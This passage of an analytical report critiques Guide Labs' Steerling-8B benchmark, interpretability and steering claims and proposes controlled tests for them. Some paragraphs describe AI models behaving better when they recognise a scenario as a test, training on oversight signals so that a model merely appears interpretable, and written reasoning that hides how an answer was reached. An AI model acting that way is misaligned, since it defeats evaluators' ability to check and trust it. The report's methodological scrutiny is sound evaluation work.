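| ARC-Challenge | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 | 53.2 | 45.9 | 79.8 | 54.4 |
| GSM8K | 44.4 | 13.1 | 17.4 | 48.7 | 46.4 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 43.9 |
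| Math | 8.0 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| Average | 51.6 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 67.3 | 57.8 |

The 10% is a relative gap. Steerling-8B's average is 6.2 points, or 10.7%, below the peers' mean of 57.8. A strict 10% margin would allow a shortfall of 5.8 points, which the model slightly exceeds.

The figure also depends heavily on which peers Guide Labs included. LLaMA2 dates from July 2023 and DeepSeek 7B from around the start of 2024, so both were at least two years old when Guide Labs announced that its model outperformed them. Without those two, the gap grows to 10.7 points, or 17%.

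Madsen and colleagues give no error bars, but the lead over LLaMA2 (3.5 points) and DeepSeek (2.4 points) is unlikely to be luck in the choice of questions. The tests range from about 1,200 questions to 14,000, so the standard error of the difference between two models' seven-test averages is only about half a point. The bigger problem is that the lead could easily come from the choice of benchmarks and from differences in setup.

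The lead depends on GSM8K. The models' scores are up to 57 points apart on that test but within 8 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, so GSM8K affects the average far more. After its main training run, Steerling-8B scored 14.0 on GSM8K, between LLaMA2 and DeepSeek. Its score rose to 44.4 after the shorter second stage, in which Guide Labs trained it about twice on a collection of mathematics text.

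Guide Labs also chose the mixture of text for that stage by testing four candidates on seven benchmarks, five of which are in the table. This is normal practice, and the three best mixtures had almost the same average score. But it means Guide Labs selected the model partly for its scores on benchmarks in the table.

Guide Labs left the other two benchmarks used in that choice, the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, out of its comparison with peers. Steerling-8B scored 8.5 on HumanEval and 11.0 on MBPP. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the report on LLaDA, gives 12.8 and 23.2 for LLaMA2 and 26.2 and 39.0 for DeepSeek. With both tests added, Steerling-8B averages 42.3, LLaMA2 41.5 and DeepSeek 45.6, so Steerling-8B loses almost all of its lead over LLaMA2 and falls behind DeepSeek.

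Madsen and colleagues copied the peer models' scores from other papers. They credit nearly all of these scores to each model's own report, but the LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 columns match results from Nie and colleagues, who tested those two models and LLaDA under one protocol. Nie and colleagues took DeepSeek's scores from its developers, who had sometimes put a different number of worked examples in the prompt.

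OLMo 2's 79.8 on ARC-Challenge is even harder to compare, since every other model in the table scored between 45.9 and 53.2. Most likely, OLMo 2 was shown all the answer options together and the others were not. This mismatch makes Steerling-8B look worse than it should, but OLMo 2 still leads by 13.7 points when ARC-Challenge is excluded.

Guide Labs also trained a version of Steerling-8B to follow instructions. It averaged 33.6 on six tests, compared with 27.9 for LLaMA2, 37.4 for DeepSeek and more than 50 for each of the other three peers. Copying scores from other papers again caused problems. Madsen and colleagues list LLaDA at 26.6 on the mathematics test and credit a paper by Nie and colleagues, but that paper reports 31.9 with one method of generating text and 42.2 with another.

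An outsider could run a proper parity test, because the weights of Steerling-8B and all six peers are public. OLMo 2, the strongest peer, and LLaDA, a diffusion model of the same size, would be good comparators. The tester would first register a margin, say 5 points, and a list of benchmarks that includes programming. They would then run every model with the same question formats and scoring code, and publish the result for each question. They should repeat multiple-choice tests several times, because the software can only estimate the probability a diffusion model assigns to an answer, and the estimate varies from run to run.

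For GSM8K, the tester would also need new problems of the same kind. Nie and colleagues tested LLaDA this way and found that its advantage in mathematics held up on problems it could not have seen. On the published scores, Steerling-8B would fail a parity test with a 5-point margin against either model, and only very large differences in setup would change that.

A parity test against other companies' models still could not show whether interpretability reduces capability. Madsen and colleagues write that the interpretable design "does not come at the cost of capability", but the other models also differ from Steerling-8B in training data, compute and architecture. The right comparison is with a copy of Steerling-8B trained on the same data without the concept layer. Guide Labs made that comparison with smaller models and found a small, fixed loss. Repeating it at full size would take a lot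 of compute, since the main training run alone took about 161,000 GPU-hours.

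## Checking a claim that a model is interpretable

A developer that calls a model interpretable may mean only that researchers can detect certain information inside it, or may mean that they can explain nearly everything it does. The first claim is much easier to support, so a checker should start by working out which one the developer is making.

### Five claims and their tests

The table distinguishes five meanings of "interpretable". Each test needs a control, because a method that works equally well on a meaningless network provides no evidence about the real one.

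| Claim | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Information can be decoded | Train a probe and measure its accuracy on new passages | The same probe on an untrained copy of the network |
| An output can be attributed | Recompute the contributions and check that they add up to the output's score | The same sum with random concepts in place of the named ones |
| The attribution is faithful | Predict what removing a part will do, then remove it and compare | Removing a random part of the same size |
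| People understand the labels | Show people what activates a concept and ask them to choose its label | Labels of closely related concepts |
| The explanation covers most of the behaviour | Delete whatever the explanation leaves out and measure the loss in performance | Deleting a random part of the same size |

Madsen and colleagues define an inherently interpretable model by five conditions that overlap with these claims. The variables in the explanation must be part of the computation that produces the output (nativeness). The explanation must predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it (agreement), and the change must be of a kind the model met in training (validity). Each label must accurately describe what its variable encodes (interpretation), and the explained parts must account for a minimum share of the prediction (coverage). Agreement and coverage each need a number:

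|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

share of the prediction explained ≥ ζ

A model could meet the definition with ζ at 50% and fail it at 95%. A developer that uses the term should therefore state which values it means.

### Controls that caught earlier methods out

The best-known control replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied it to methods meant to highlight the pixels in a photograph that mattered most to a network's answer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its highlights should look very different from those of a trained one. With some methods, such as guided backpropagation, the highlights still outlined the object after the team randomised the network's upper layers. Much of the outline came from edges in the photograph,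 although people had taken these pictures as evidence of what a network had learned.

Probes have the same weakness. Madsen and colleagues cite experiments in which probes recovered information with high accuracy from randomised representations. An untrained network's representations still carry information about which words are in the input, and a probe can often predict the topic from the words alone. The useful measure is how much more accurate the probe is on the trained network than on an untrained one.

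In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and scored the resulting features with an automated method. The features looked about as interpretable as those from trained models. A high automated score therefore can't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

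Several incompatible explanations may also fit the same model equally well. Madsen and colleagues, citing Méloux and colleagues (2025), say that explanations computed after training are not "identifiable", meaning that the evidence does not single out one correct explanation. A developer can test for this by retraining the model from a different random start and checking whether the explanations agree. Guide Labs fixed Steerling-8B's list of known concepts before training, so their names would carry over to a second run, but the roughly 100,000 discovered concepts might differ.

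### Why Steerling-8B's exact sum proves little

Steerling-8B splits the score of each possible token into contributions from known concepts, discovered concepts and a residual, and the three always add up. But the way the model computes the residual guarantees this:

state passed to the output step = known + discovered + residual

residual = original hidden state − known − discovered

Substituting the second line into the first gives back the original hidden state, as Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix. The finished model would therefore produce the same text with the concept layer deleted, provided nobody edits the concepts. The contributions would also still add up exactly if random directions replaced all the concept directions, because the residual would make up the difference.

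During training, Guide Labs randomly dropped parts of the residual, which pushed the model to put useful information into the concepts. It also sometimes replaced the model's estimates of the concepts with the correct labels. These measures may have worked well, but the exact sum isn't evidence that they did.

A correct contribution can also mislead readers about why the model chose a token. Suppose "football" contributes 3.5 of the 6.0 score for "goal" and 4.5 of the 5.0 score for the rival token "match". Removing "football" lowers the scores to 2.5 and 0.5, which raises the model's odds of choosing "goal" over "match" from 2.7:1 (e¹) to 7.4:1 (e²). So "football" raised the score of "goal" but made the model less likely to choose it over "match". An explanation of a choice therefore has to compare contributions across the likely alternatives.

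### Could the concepts be for show?

A reader of Guide Labs' announcement raised a related objection on the forum site GreaterWrong. Guide Labs trains the model's concept activations to match labels, and the reader worried that this could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The reader called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to check it. Such training can teach the model to produce good signals without having the property they are meant to indicate.

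The nativeness and agreement conditions are Madsen and colleagues' best answer. They argue that the concepts lie on the path from the hidden state to the output, and that each contribution predicts exactly how an edit at that point will change the score, so ξ is zero.

The two conditions in this answer do not show that the model relies on its concepts. In an unedited run, the concepts are on the path, but they cancel out. The exact prediction holds when an edit changes a concept's contribution and leaves the residual alone, but it would also hold for any other vector, including a random one, because the final step is linear.

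Removing the residual is a better test of the objection. The concepts then no longer cancel out, and the model has to predict from them alone. Tests that edit concepts to change behaviour are also relevant to the objection.

### Tracing to the prompt and the training data

Madsen and colleagues trace an output to the prompt by replacing a word with a mask token, which marks a blank, and measuring how much the output's score falls. They define the word's importance as the size of that fall. This method satisfies the validity condition because the model was trained on masked text.

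The software estimates the effect with integrated gradients, a method that moves in small steps from the mask's numerical representation to the word's and adds up the changes in the score. The inputs in between are blends of mask and word, which the model never saw in training. The sum still approaches the true effect of masking a word if the software blends only that word. But the usual version of the method blends all the words together, so the way it divides credit among them depends on how the model responds to unfamiliar blends. A tester can avoid relying on these blends by masking the top-ranked words directly and comparing the effect with that of masking random words.

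For training data, Madsen and colleagues acknowledged in August that the method searches for "similarity not causation". They also say the similarity scores are sure to reflect the model's own representation when the model that encodes the documents is the one making the predictions. Steerling-8B's index doesn't meet that condition, because a different model encoded the documents and a small extra network converts Steerling-8B's representations into that model's format. The ranking may therefore differ from what Steerling-8B itself represents as similar.

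### The four metrics

Madsen and colleagues report four measurements of Steerling-8B's interpretability at three stages of training.

| Metric | What it measures | Main training | Second stage | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Errors in detecting known concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Overlap between known and discovered concepts | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
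| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of a token's score that comes from concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Known concept alignment (1–5, higher is better) | Match between a concept's label and the tokens it promotes | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes these as tests of "four necessary properties" of the concept layer. The properties are necessary but not sufficient, because a model could do well on all four tests and still have concepts that encode more than their labels describe.

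The independence loss nearly doubled during instruction training, so the version people would chat with separates its concepts less cleanly. The loss also detects only linear overlap, so known and discovered concepts could share information in nonlinear ways without raising it.

Guide Labs also wrote that Steerling-8B's independence loss was "better than predicted" from smaller models. The actual loss was 1.55, which is better than the 2.16 forecast from total computing power. But Madsen and colleagues also made a forecast that treated model size and amount of data separately, which fitted the smaller models better and predicted 0.62. By that forecast, the result was much worse than expected.

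### How much of the output the concepts carry

Concept contribution is the measure behind the announcement's "over 84%". The August paper gives the formula that was missing in February, where each term is a part's contribution to a token's score and the bars mean that the sign is ignored:

share = (|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

The formula ignores signs, so large contributions that cancel each other can hide an important residual. Suppose known concepts add 10 to a score, discovered concepts subtract 9 and the residual adds 1. The concepts' share is 19/20, or 95%, but the final score is 2, and half of it comes from the residual.

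The 84% share also includes the unlabelled discovered concepts, so it could be 70% known and 14% discovered, or 4% known and 80% discovered. People could follow most of the explanation in the first case but very little in the second. After the second stage of training, the model uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts at each position, so up to four fifths of the concepts behind a score may be discovered ones. Anyone with the weights can compute the known, discovered and residual shares separately, and Guide Labs should publish all three.

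Design choices can change the share without making the model easier to understand. In tests on a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues compressed the table of discovered concepts to save memory, and the share fell from about 90% to 80%. When they trained a version with no residual, the share rose to 100% by construction, but that version was less capable.

That version scored about 31% on HellaSwag, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Each HellaSwag question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. Without the residual, the model therefore lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing at this size.

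For the February announcement, Guide Labs instead removed the residual from the finished 8-billion-parameter model and reported a "small effect", which is the company's best evidence that the model relies on its concepts. To judge whether an effect is small, a checker has to compare it with the model's advantage over guessing. Steerling-8B scores 64.2% on WinoGrande, where each question has two options and guessing would score about 50%, so a five-point loss would remove about a third of that advantage.

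Even if removing the residual did no harm, that wouldn't show which concepts the model relies on. Guide Labs trained the discovered concepts to reconstruct whatever the known concepts left out, so they can carry information that would otherwise be in the residual, even if nobody understands them. A tester should also run the model with only the known concepts, and then with only the discovered ones. As a control, the tester should remove a random part of the hidden state as large as the residual. If that does as little harm as removing the residual, the original result may show only that the model tolerates small disturbances.

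### Detecting concepts that are almost never there

Guide Labs reported that Steerling-8B detects known concepts with 96.2% AUC. A detector's usefulness depends on how common the concept is, which AUC doesn't take into account.

A detector that catches 90% of the passages containing a concept and wrongly flags 10% of the others would have an AUC of about 96%, if its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. If one passage in a thousand contains the concept, a detector run on 100,000 passages would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,990.

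| | Contain the concept | Do not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 9,990 |

Only 90 of the 10,080 flagged passages contain the concept, or 0.9%. Fewer than 1 in 100 detections is right.

The average concept in Steerling-8B's list is rarer than that. To check the Atlas labelling system, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate 12.2 million labels on 2.93 million passages, about four per passage. A second check used 4.93 million labels on 597,000 passages, about eight per passage. There are 33,732 possible labels, so the average one applies to between 0.01% and 0.02% of passages. In a passage with eight concepts, the detector with the same error rates would correctly find about seven and wrongly report about 3,370 others.

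In practice, the limit of 32 known concepts per position prevents large numbers of false alarms, and a stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases. However, the AUC doesn't measure how many of those 32 concepts are right. Guide Labs should report precision, the share of detections that are correct, at the setting the product uses.

Automatic labels cannot supply that figure because they don't record which concepts are absent, so people would have to read a random sample of detections. Ismail and colleagues describe a measurement against "ground-truth annotations", but Atlas's annotations also come from a model. If Guide Labs used the same method in February, the 96.2% AUC measures how closely Steerling-8B's detections match another AI system's labels for what a passage contains.

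Rarity also makes the concept loss of 0.002 hard to interpret. The loss is an average over all 33,732 known concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. A detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability, equal to the average frequency, would have a loss of about 0.001 with four labels per passage and 0.002 with eight. Steerling-8B's loss is close to this, so the loss alone doesn't show that the model detects concepts better than such a detector would. The AUC does show that it ranks passages better.

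### Whether the labels are right

Madsen and colleagues tested the labels of known concepts on people in two phases. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. Nine people, who saw only the words, named each list and rated how clearly it formed a recognisable concept. Of their ratings, 55% were clear, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent.

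In the second phase, eight people rated how well several names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas, written by a language model | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |
| Deliberately generic filler | 1.62 |

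The related concepts are a good control because they show that people weren't just approving any plausible name. The study is decent evidence that Atlas's labels are sensible, although 34 concepts are a tiny sample of the list.

Madsen and colleagues offer the study as a test of their interpretation condition, which requires the label to describe what the model's variable encodes. But the words came from passages that Atlas had labelled, and participants saw nothing from inside the model. The study is therefore not evidence about Steerling-8B, since it could have produced the same results if the model had learned nothing about any of the concepts.

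Known concept alignment does test the model's internals. For each concept, the software finds the tokens whose scores the concept raises most, and a language model rates how well those tokens match the concept's label. The average rating after the second stage of training was 3.77, just below 4, which the rating instructions define as mostly matching with minor noise.

The rater, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, also named the groups of tags behind the concepts, so it may rate its own labels too highly. The best control would be to have it rate the same tokens against the labels of related concepts, as the human study did. If those labels also scored 3.5, the 3.77 would be very weak evidence that the original labels are accurate.

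Madsen and colleagues say that no training objective directly rewards alignment, which is fair for the main training run but less so for the second stage. In that stage, they trained the model to produce a concept's characteristic words whenever someone injects the concept, which comes close to rewarding alignment. Alignment rose by only 0.04 points during the second stage, so this training probably had little effect on the score.

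For the discovered concepts, Guide Labs reads the tokens a concept promotes and then chooses a label. On a calculated measure of coherence, most known concepts scored around 0.35–0.45 and most discovered ones around 0.20–0.30. Guide Labs also compared the concepts with random directions in three other models and found that those directions promoted tokens with no clear theme. This is a weak comparison, because few people expect random directions to be meaningful. Comparing the concepts with features from a sparse autoencoder would be fairer.

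Labels based on promoted tokens also describe only what a concept does to the output. A concept that promotes the names of medicines might be active in medical advice, in crime stories or in both. To find out, a tester would have to show people random passages where the concept is strongly active, mixed with passages where it isn't, and ask them to tell the two apart using the label.

### Concept leakage

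A concept's activation is a number between 0 and 1, so it can hold more than a yes or no and leak information that the concept's label doesn't cover. For example, a model could set "sports" to 0.81 in passages about men and 0.84 in passages about women, then use the difference to choose a pronoun.

Ordinary training encourages leakage, because any extra information that helps the model predict words lowers its error. Madsen and colleagues counter this by sometimes replacing the model's estimates with the correct labels, since a fixed label can't carry hidden information. In the smaller experimental model, alignment was about 2.6 when these labels were phased out completely during main training, compared with 3.7 when half remained. For Steerling-8B, they kept half during main training and phased them out in the second stage. Alignment held up, but it measures only which tokens a concept promotes,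 so it wouldn't reveal a hidden signal in the activation.

A direct test would collect passages with identical concept labels and train a probe to predict something the labels leave out, such as the gender of the people described. The probe's only input would be the exact activations of the known concepts. A control probe given only the yes-or-no labels should do no better than chance. If the first probe does clearly better than the control, the concept activations leak information that isn't in the labels.

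Leakage is hardest to rule out when concepts tend to occur together. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) controls for this with artificial sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject are known. For example, the researchers can vary how often positive sentiment occurs with the past tense and check whether a feature still responds to only one of them. A tester could run Steerling-8B on such sentences and see whether its sentiment concepts respond when only the tense changes.

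### Models without public weights

Developers of closed models sometimes cite evidence from a model's internals too. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported finding internal representations linked to the model's recognition that a scenario was artificial. When its researchers suppressed some of them, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the researchers changed the representations and saw the behaviour change. But they could still have misidentified what the representations encode, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment without access to the model's activations.

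An outsider can test what the claim implies about behaviour. If recognising a test makes a model behave better, it should behave worse in realistic scenarios than in obviously artificial ones. A tester could write pairs of scenarios that differ only in realism and compare the rates of misbehaviour. A clear difference would fit Anthropic's account, though it couldn't show that the representations Anthropic found were responsible. If there was no difference, the realistic scenarios might not have been realistic enough.

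Outsiders can also check which parts of a prompt affect a model's answers by deleting or replacing those parts and sampling many answers. As a control, they can change other parts of similar length. This works on any model that accepts text, but closed models may respond oddly to gaps in a prompt, so replacing a detail with a plausible alternative is usually safer than deleting it.

A model's written reasoning is easier to obtain than its activations, but it isn't a record of them. Madsen and colleagues cite several studies in which language models wrote plausible reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached the answer. A tester can plant a hint in the prompt, see whether it changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. If the hint often changes the answer but rarely appears in the reasoning, the reasoning is not a reliable explanation.

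For everything else, a reader depends on what the developer discloses. For a claim based on internal features, the developer should say how many features its researchers examined, how they chose the labels and what happened when they suppressed random features instead. For a claim that a probe detects deception or misuse, the developer should give the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic and an estimate of how common the behaviour is. A reader needs both to tell whether most of the alarms are real.

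## Checking a claim that a model can be steered

Almost any large edit to a model's internal activations will change its output. A developer that calls its model steerable therefore has to show that people can get the change they want without making the rest of the output worse, and that steering has some advantage over asking for the change in the prompt.

### What a steering report must contain

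| Result | How to measure it | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the target | Share of outputs that show the intended change, over randomly drawn concepts and prompts | How often steering works |
| Damage | Text quality and scores on unrelated tasks, with and without steering | Whether the model lost other abilities |
| Range of strengths | Success and damage at several strengths, from very weak to too strong | Whether the developer picked a lucky setting |
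| Random control | The same edit with random concepts or directions, plus a second unsteered run | Whether any disturbance, or chance alone, would have done the same |
| Prompting | The same request, in words, in the prompt | Whether steering is worth the trouble |

How much damage a test finds depends on the steering strength and on what the tester measures. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering to make models judge arguments by their logic rather than their content. The models stayed fluent at strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6 and became clearly less fluent from 0.8. Their scores on factual knowledge fell sharply, while their scores on formal logic often held up better. A developer that tested only fluency and logic would have missed the main damage.

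Researchers usually have a language model score the outputs, so they should check its scores against human ones. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a judge model labeled each output as normal, on the target concept, or corrupted, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 94% of a sample.

### Why demonstrations are not enough

A prepared demonstration shows that steering can work, but not how often it does. If steering works on 30% of attempts, a developer that makes ten attempts at each of five examples has an 87% chance of getting at least one good output for every example.

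Whether steering succeeds is also partly predictable. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a collection of 1.4 million steered outputs covering 150 concepts. A simple classifier could predict how well steering would work on new concepts from the model's hidden states in the first few steps of writing, with a score of about 0.7 out of 1. Some cases are therefore easier to steer than others, so success on a chosen example may not carry over to a new one.

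In June 2026, Guide Labs launched Clarity, a chat platform running on an instruction-tuned version of Steerling-8B. Its launch post included a description of a computer scientist that presented the scientist as a man. After the company suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description was gender neutral, and Guide Labs concluded that users could be "more confident in this chatbot's ability to support the hiring process". The example shows only that suppression changed the wording of one text. To support the claim about hiring, Guide Labs would have to give the model identical CVs under men's and women's names and compare its ratings with and without suppression.

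### Steering against prompting

AxBench, a benchmark introduced in 2025, compares ways of making a model express a given concept. It tests them with 500 concepts on two of Google's small Gemma models. Prompting worked best, fine-tuning came second, and sparse autoencoders did badly.

In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, if researchers use labelled examples to choose and name the features. But fine-tuning ranked second to prompting on AxBench, so this doesn't show that autoencoders match prompting. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic amplified one feature and its chatbot kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. With careful tuning, steering worked better than the AxBench results suggested, but still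 not as well as a direct instruction in the system prompt. Steering several Eiffel Tower features at once was only marginally better than steering one.

A later benchmark suggests that the gap depends on how specific the request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tests behaviours at three levels of detail and takes the harmonic mean of the scores, which is low if any one of them is low. Prompting averaged around 3.0 across three models. The table gives results for three steering methods on one of those models, Gemma-2-9B.

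| Steering method | Broadest level | Most specific level |
|---|---|---|
| PCA (no training) | 1.67 | 0.05 |
| DiffMean (no training) | 2.76 | 0.07 |
| RePS (trained) | 2.94 | 1.72 |

Steering could match or even beat prompting at the broadest level, but the two untrained methods failed almost completely at the most specific level. A developer that demonstrates steering on broad topics has therefore tested it where it tends to work best.

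Steering can work better than prompting in some cases. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that moderate steering made a model reason in Chinese in 98.0% of examples while keeping 80.5% accuracy. It controlled the language much more strongly than a prompt did, though with more formatting failures.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) suggests why steering often does worse than prompting. A prompt strongly affects how a model processes some tokens and barely affects others, and popular steering methods don't reproduce this pattern. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained small models to imitate it, steering compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. So prompting is a hard baseline to beat, but that doesn't justify a developer leaving it out.

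### How Guide Labs steers Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues write that steering is "not possible in other existing models". The results above show that this is wrong, and they call the underlying technique well established in the same section of their paper. Steerling-8B is unusual because it learns a direction for each concept during training, so nobody has to estimate one afterwards.

To inject a concept, the software adds the concept's direction *e* to the hidden state *h* at every position the model has not yet filled in:

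*h* → *h* + *γe*

It repeats this at every layer from a chosen one onwards. Because some directions affect the output more than others, the software sets the strength *γ* separately for each concept, so that the direction's largest direct effect on any token's score equals a fixed target.

To suppress a concept, the software subtracts its direction and then lowers the scores of the tokens that the concept promotes. It leaves other tokens alone, because plain subtraction would raise the scores of tokens that the concept makes less likely. For a concept about publishing, these include unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Since part of the method works directly on the vocabulary, a good control would be to penalise the same words without editing the hidden state. The software combines concepts by adding their directions.

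Nguyen demonstrated all three operations in February. He steered a neutral prompt, "Things to know before you start", towards five subjects, and suppressed a concept about landlord and tenant law in a prompt about an unreturned deposit. But his scores for 100 concepts covered only injection, so readers had only examples by which to judge suppression and combination.

In March, Guide Labs reported that suppression reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. One of the methods tested copies the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes them on the model's response to another prompt. A model that refused everything would score 0%, so the result means little without the refusal rate on harmless prompts, which the post does not include. The post also does not compare suppression with prompting, and the company acknowledges that it has "only begun to stress-test" the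 approach.

The missing comparison matters because Guide Labs wrote in the Clarity post that modified prompts can often have the same effect as amplification. The company argues for steering on the grounds that suppression can hold even when a prompt is designed to elicit the unwanted output. It could test this by running the same hostile prompts on a model with the concept suppressed and on one given a written instruction to avoid the subject.

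### The scores in the August paper

Madsen and colleagues compared injection with prompting, using a procedure based on AxBench. They drew 72 concepts at random and had the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. For the prompting condition, they put the concept's label and description in front of the prompt. A judge model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, gave each continuation two separate scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality.

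| Training stage | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Main training | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Main training | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Second stage | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced much worse text, so prompting did better overall. It did so even though the model was a base model, which has learned to continue text rather than follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model would probably respond to prompts even better.

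After main training, about a third of the less common concepts never activated, however strongly the team injected them. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model not having been trained with injected concepts, so they added such training in the second stage. In a controlled comparison on a shorter run, this steering training raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 and left benchmark scores almost unchanged.

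The final second-stage model scored 1.148, just below the earlier 1.156 for prompting. The two scores come from different versions of the model, and the paper has no prompting score for the later one, so the scores don't show which method now does better. The paper also has no steering scores for the instruction-tuned version, the kind that Clarity's users get.

The harmonic mean in the table can also make steering look better than it is, because it combines the average concept score with the average quality score. Suppose one output scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2. Both averages are 1, so the harmonic mean is 1, although neither output is useful. Madsen and colleagues also calculated the harmonic mean for each output separately and then averaged the results, which gave 0.963 instead of 1.148. They don't report this stricter figure for prompting.

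The tables from Madsen and colleagues report steering success, a partial measure of damage and, for one version, a comparison with prompting. They do not include a range of steering strengths or a random control. Steering in random directions would probably not produce the target concept, but it would show how much of the loss in quality any disturbance of that size would cause. Madsen and colleagues do not describe checking the judge against human ratings. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes a broader design that varies each method's strength and runs the less demanding measurements on all 500 AxBench concepts and the more demanding ones on 50.

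### An outside test on 400 clinical cases

In March 2026, Basu, Patel and colleagues published *Interpretability without actionability*, which tests whether steering can correct a model's mistakes. They gave 400 patient messages and notes to Steerling-8B and asked it whether each contained a hazard that needed action. Physicians had judged that 144 did. A physician wrote half of the cases for the study, including 132 of the hazards, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme.

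For each case, the software used the other cases to pick the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed. The team then overrode those concepts with fixed values between 0 and 1, or with values typical of caught hazards. As a control, the team overrode random concepts.

Without steering, Steerling-8B caught 47 of the 132 physician-written hazards and missed 85. The table shows how steering changed this.

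| Edit | Misses corrected (of 85) | Detections lost (of 47) | Hazards detected (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | — | 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high value from caught hazards | 19 | 24 | 42 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 | 44 |

Basu and colleagues call zero the best of the five fixed settings they tried for the hazard concepts, but at that setting the model detected eight fewer hazards than before. Changing random concepts instead did slightly less harm.

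They report no significant difference between hazard and random concepts (p = 0.84), using McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where two conditions disagree. But the 0.84 cannot come from comparing the 39 detections with the 44, because that gives a p-value between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on how many hazards both settings caught. The published figure may come from another steering strength or include the harmless cases. The difference is not significant either way, but with so few cases, the hazard concepts could still have a true advantage of up to about ten percentage points.

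### Three methods on a second model

Basu and colleagues also tried three methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba that caught 65 of the 144 hazards unaided. One method amplified features from a sparse autoencoder. The other two, activation patching and a "truthfulness separator vector", are nearly the same, because each adds the average difference between caught and missed hazards to the hidden state, at neighbouring layers.

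| Method | Strength | Misses corrected (of 79) | Detections lost (of 65) | Hazards detected (of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| Activation patching | 1 | 6 | 6 | 65 |
| Activation patching | 5 | 16 | 5 | 76 |
| Truthfulness vector | 1 | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| Truthfulness vector | 10 | 19 | 4 | 80 |
| Random direction | 1 | 7 | 7 | 65 |
| Random direction | 5 | 3 | 9 | 59 |

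The gains at high strength are the study's best evidence that steering can correct errors. However, the team calculated the directions from the same cases it tested them on, ran out of computing time for a random control at strength 10, and does not report how many false alarms the steered model raised. The autoencoder result is also suspicious, because replacing a hidden state with an autoencoder's imperfect copy would normally change at least some wording, and Basu and colleagues report no change in any output. They suggest that later layers compensated, but a software fault seems at least as likely.

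They also trained probes on Qwen's hidden states, which distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%, and concluded that the hidden states contain far more information about hazards than the model uses in its responses. This probably overstates how much they contain, because most of the hazards were written by physicians and most of the harmless cases were real messages. A probe that recognised only writing style would reach an AUC of about 83%. A fairer test would use only the physician-written cases.

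### How far to trust the clinical result

The biggest problem with the Steerling-8B test is that the model could barely do the task, and steering is unlikely to bring out an ability the model hardly has. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. On the real patient messages, it flagged a third of each. Guide Labs had released a base model, and Basu and colleagues instructed it to act as a triage assistant.

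The changes in the table may also be mostly due to chance. The average concept had an activation of about 0.0001, so setting 20 random ones to zero should do almost nothing. Yet the answer changed for 55 of the 132 hazards. Basu and colleagues produced the baseline answers at a temperature of 1.0, at which the model chooses its words partly at random. If the model had flagged a random third of the cases on a second run, it would have "corrected" about 28 misses and "lost" about 31 detections, close to the 26 and 29 in the random control. A second unsteered run would have shown how many answers change on their own, but the study didn't include one.

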